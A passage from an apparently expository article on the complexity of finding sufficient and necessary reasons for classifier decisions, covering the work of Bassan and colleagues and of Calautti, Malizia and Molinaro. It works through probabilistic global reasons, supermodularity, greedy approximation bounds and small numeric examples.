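Bassan and colleagues prove that this is hard using the subset sum problem. Each number becomes the weight of a feature, an extra feature gets weight 1/2, and the threshold is T + 1/4. The extra feature can change the decision only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly T. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and T = 12, the model returns yes when

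3a + 5b + 9c + ½d ≥ 12.25.

With a = c = 1 and b = 0, the total is 12 if d = 0 and 12.5 if d = 1, so d matters. If T = 11, no selection gives the right sum, so d is redundant.

As in the proof for two linear models that vote, the hardness depends on weights with many digits. Many realistic cases are easy because even 20 binary features have about a million possible settings, and at least one usually brings the total close enough to the threshold for a given feature to change the decision.

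Bassan and colleagues conclude that, for this task, linear models are easier to interpret one decision at a time, while trees and networks are easier to interpret as a whole. The conclusion about trees and networks is weaker than it sounds. The global task is easier because its condition is so strict that it leaves no choice of features, and the result is only a list of the features the model uses, which for many networks would be almost all of them.

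### Averaging over inputs

To get smaller sets, Bassan and colleagues turn to probabilities in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They take the probability that fixing S keeps the decision for an input x, and average it over random inputs x from the distribution D. S is a global probabilistic reason if

v(S) = E_{x∼D} [ Pr_{z∼D}( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ] ≥ δ.

We can read v(S) as the chance that two random inputs that agree on S get the same class.

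For a single input, the probability can fall when we fix another feature, but the average never falls. The two-ones classifier, which returns no when exactly two of its three features are 1, shows the difference under the uniform distribution:

| Number of fixed features | Probability for (1, 1, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
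| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To see why, group the inputs by their values on S. If a share p of a group gets a yes, two random members have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another yes/no feature splits the group in two. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the group that go into the two parts, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of yeses in them. The average then rises by

2q₁q₀(p₁ − p₀)²,

which is never negative. In the two-ones classifier, 5/8 of all inputs get a yes. Fixing feature 1 splits them into halves with yes shares of 1/2 and 3/4, which raises the average by 1/32. Inputs with feature 1 at 1 become harder to predict, but those with feature 1 at 0 more than make up for it. The argument works for any distribution, and Bassan and colleagues extend it to more classes and to numeric features.

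Because the averaged form is monotone, deletion finds an irreducible set. There can again be many such sets, and the order of deletion determines which one is found. In the four-weight model with δ = 0.6, feature 1 alone is enough, with an average of 0.78. But if deletion starts with feature 1, it removes that feature and ends with {2,3,4}, whose average is 0.625.

### Computing the average

For a tree with independent features, we can compute v(S) by summing, over all pairs of leaves with the same class, the probability that two inputs agreeing on S reach those leaves. Deletion therefore takes polynomial time, whereas finding irreducible probabilistic reasons for a tree's individual decisions is intractable unless P = NP.

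With an empirical distribution, the same is true of any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including networks and tree ensembles. We run the classifier once on each record and reuse the results for every feature set S we test. For each S, we group the records by their values on S and count the classes in each group.

But any set of features that distinguishes all the records has v = 1, whatever the classifier computes, just as an income that occurs only once in a dataset is a reason with probability 1. In principle, 16 yes/no features can distinguish 60,000 records. When a set does this, we learn little from its score about new records.

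### Supermodularity and the smallest set

If the features are independent, v is also supermodular, meaning that fixing a feature adds at least as much to the average when more features are already fixed. In the three-test tree under the uniform distribution, fixing Z alone adds nothing, because half of the inputs get a yes whichever value Z takes. Fixing Z adds 0.125 if X is already fixed, and 0.25 if both X and Y are.

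This happens because we square the difference p₁ − p₀. While X and Y are free, opposite effects of Z in different cases cancel before we square. Once X and Y are fixed, we square the effect in each case separately, so the effects no longer cancel.

Bassan and colleagues show that this can fail if the features depend on each other. Suppose a classifier returns feature 1, and feature 2 usually has the same value. In their example, fixing feature 2 alone raises the average from 0.52 to 0.60, because feature 2 helps predict feature 1. If feature 1 is already fixed, also fixing feature 2 doesn't raise the average any further.

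For a set that is close to the smallest, they use a greedy method that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the average most. They prove that its result is larger than the smallest set by at most a constant times

1/(1 − κ) + ln( v(all features) / minᵢ v({i}) ).

With two classes, the logarithm is at most 0.69, so the first term matters more. It depends on the curvature κ, which measures how much the features work in combination. For each feature, divide what it adds when nothing else is fixed by what it adds when everything else is. The smallest of these ratios is 1 − κ. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, which would make κ zero or negative for every supermodular function.)

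In the four-weight model, feature 4 adds 0.031 when it comes first and 0.125 when it comes last, so 1/(1 − κ) is 4. In the three-test tree, Z adds nothing when it comes first, so κ = 1 and there is no guarantee.

By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that for a single input, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded approximation factor for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

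The positive result for networks is less useful than this contrast suggests, because it assumes an empirical distribution with independent features. If m yes/no features vary in a dataset and are exactly independent, the dataset must contain all 2ᵐ combinations. A dataset of 60,000 records can then have at most 15 features that vary, and we could find the smallest set by testing at most 32,768 subsets. The guarantee is more useful for trees, where we can compute the average for independent features without a dataset.

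### A good average can hide bad cases

A set with a high average probability may be a poor explanation of a particular decision. In the four-weight model, fixing feature 1 gives an average of 0.78. But the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gets a no, while the other seven inputs with feature 1 set to 1 get a yes, so fixing feature 1 preserves this input's decision with a probability of only 1/8.

Rare classes make this worse. If a bank rejects 95 percent of applicants, the empty set keeps the decision with an average probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. It is therefore a global reason at δ = 0.9, although for an approved applicant it keeps the decision with probability only 0.05.

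A very high average limits how many inputs can have a low probability. If the average is 0.99, at most one input in ten can have a probability of 0.9 or less. But the average does not identify those inputs, so an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected her still needs a reason for the decision in her own case.

### Conditions on feature values

A global set of features also doesn't show which values lead to which class. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) uses the same name for a condition that guarantees a given class for every input that meets it. The condition consists of comparisons that must all hold, each stating that a feature equals, or does not equal, a value or another feature. In the paper's example, a bank's model approves everyone who has stable employment and whose debt status equals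 their credit history, meaning they have both debt and a good history, or neither.

In the admission classifier, "passed the exam and applied before" guarantees admission. So does "passed the exam and either applied before or has a high GPA, but not both". Each condition covers four of the seven kinds of applicant that the classifier admits, and neither group of four contains the other.

Checking such a condition is easy for linear models, although checking a global set of features is not. The condition gives the values, so there is only one worst case to compute, and features that must be equal act like a single feature with their combined weight. Checking is coNP-complete for networks and for decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can merge. Diagrams are hard because a path that tests several features required to be equal is in effect testing the same feature repeatedly.

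In *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) study necessary rather than sufficient conditions, which every input in a class must meet. For example, passing the exam is necessary for admission. Such conditions can reveal bias, as when a model gives loans only to men.

Joining two necessary conditions with "and" gives another necessary condition, so each class has one strongest necessary condition, up to rewording. We can find it by testing each possible comparison separately, and the number of comparisons grows only as n². The whole procedure takes polynomial time for linear models, trees and decision diagrams, but for networks each test is coNP-complete.

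Sufficient conditions have no such shortcut, because the language usually cannot express two of them joined with "or". For diagrams and networks, deciding whether a sufficient condition can be made more general is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as finding a smallest reason for a single decision of a network.
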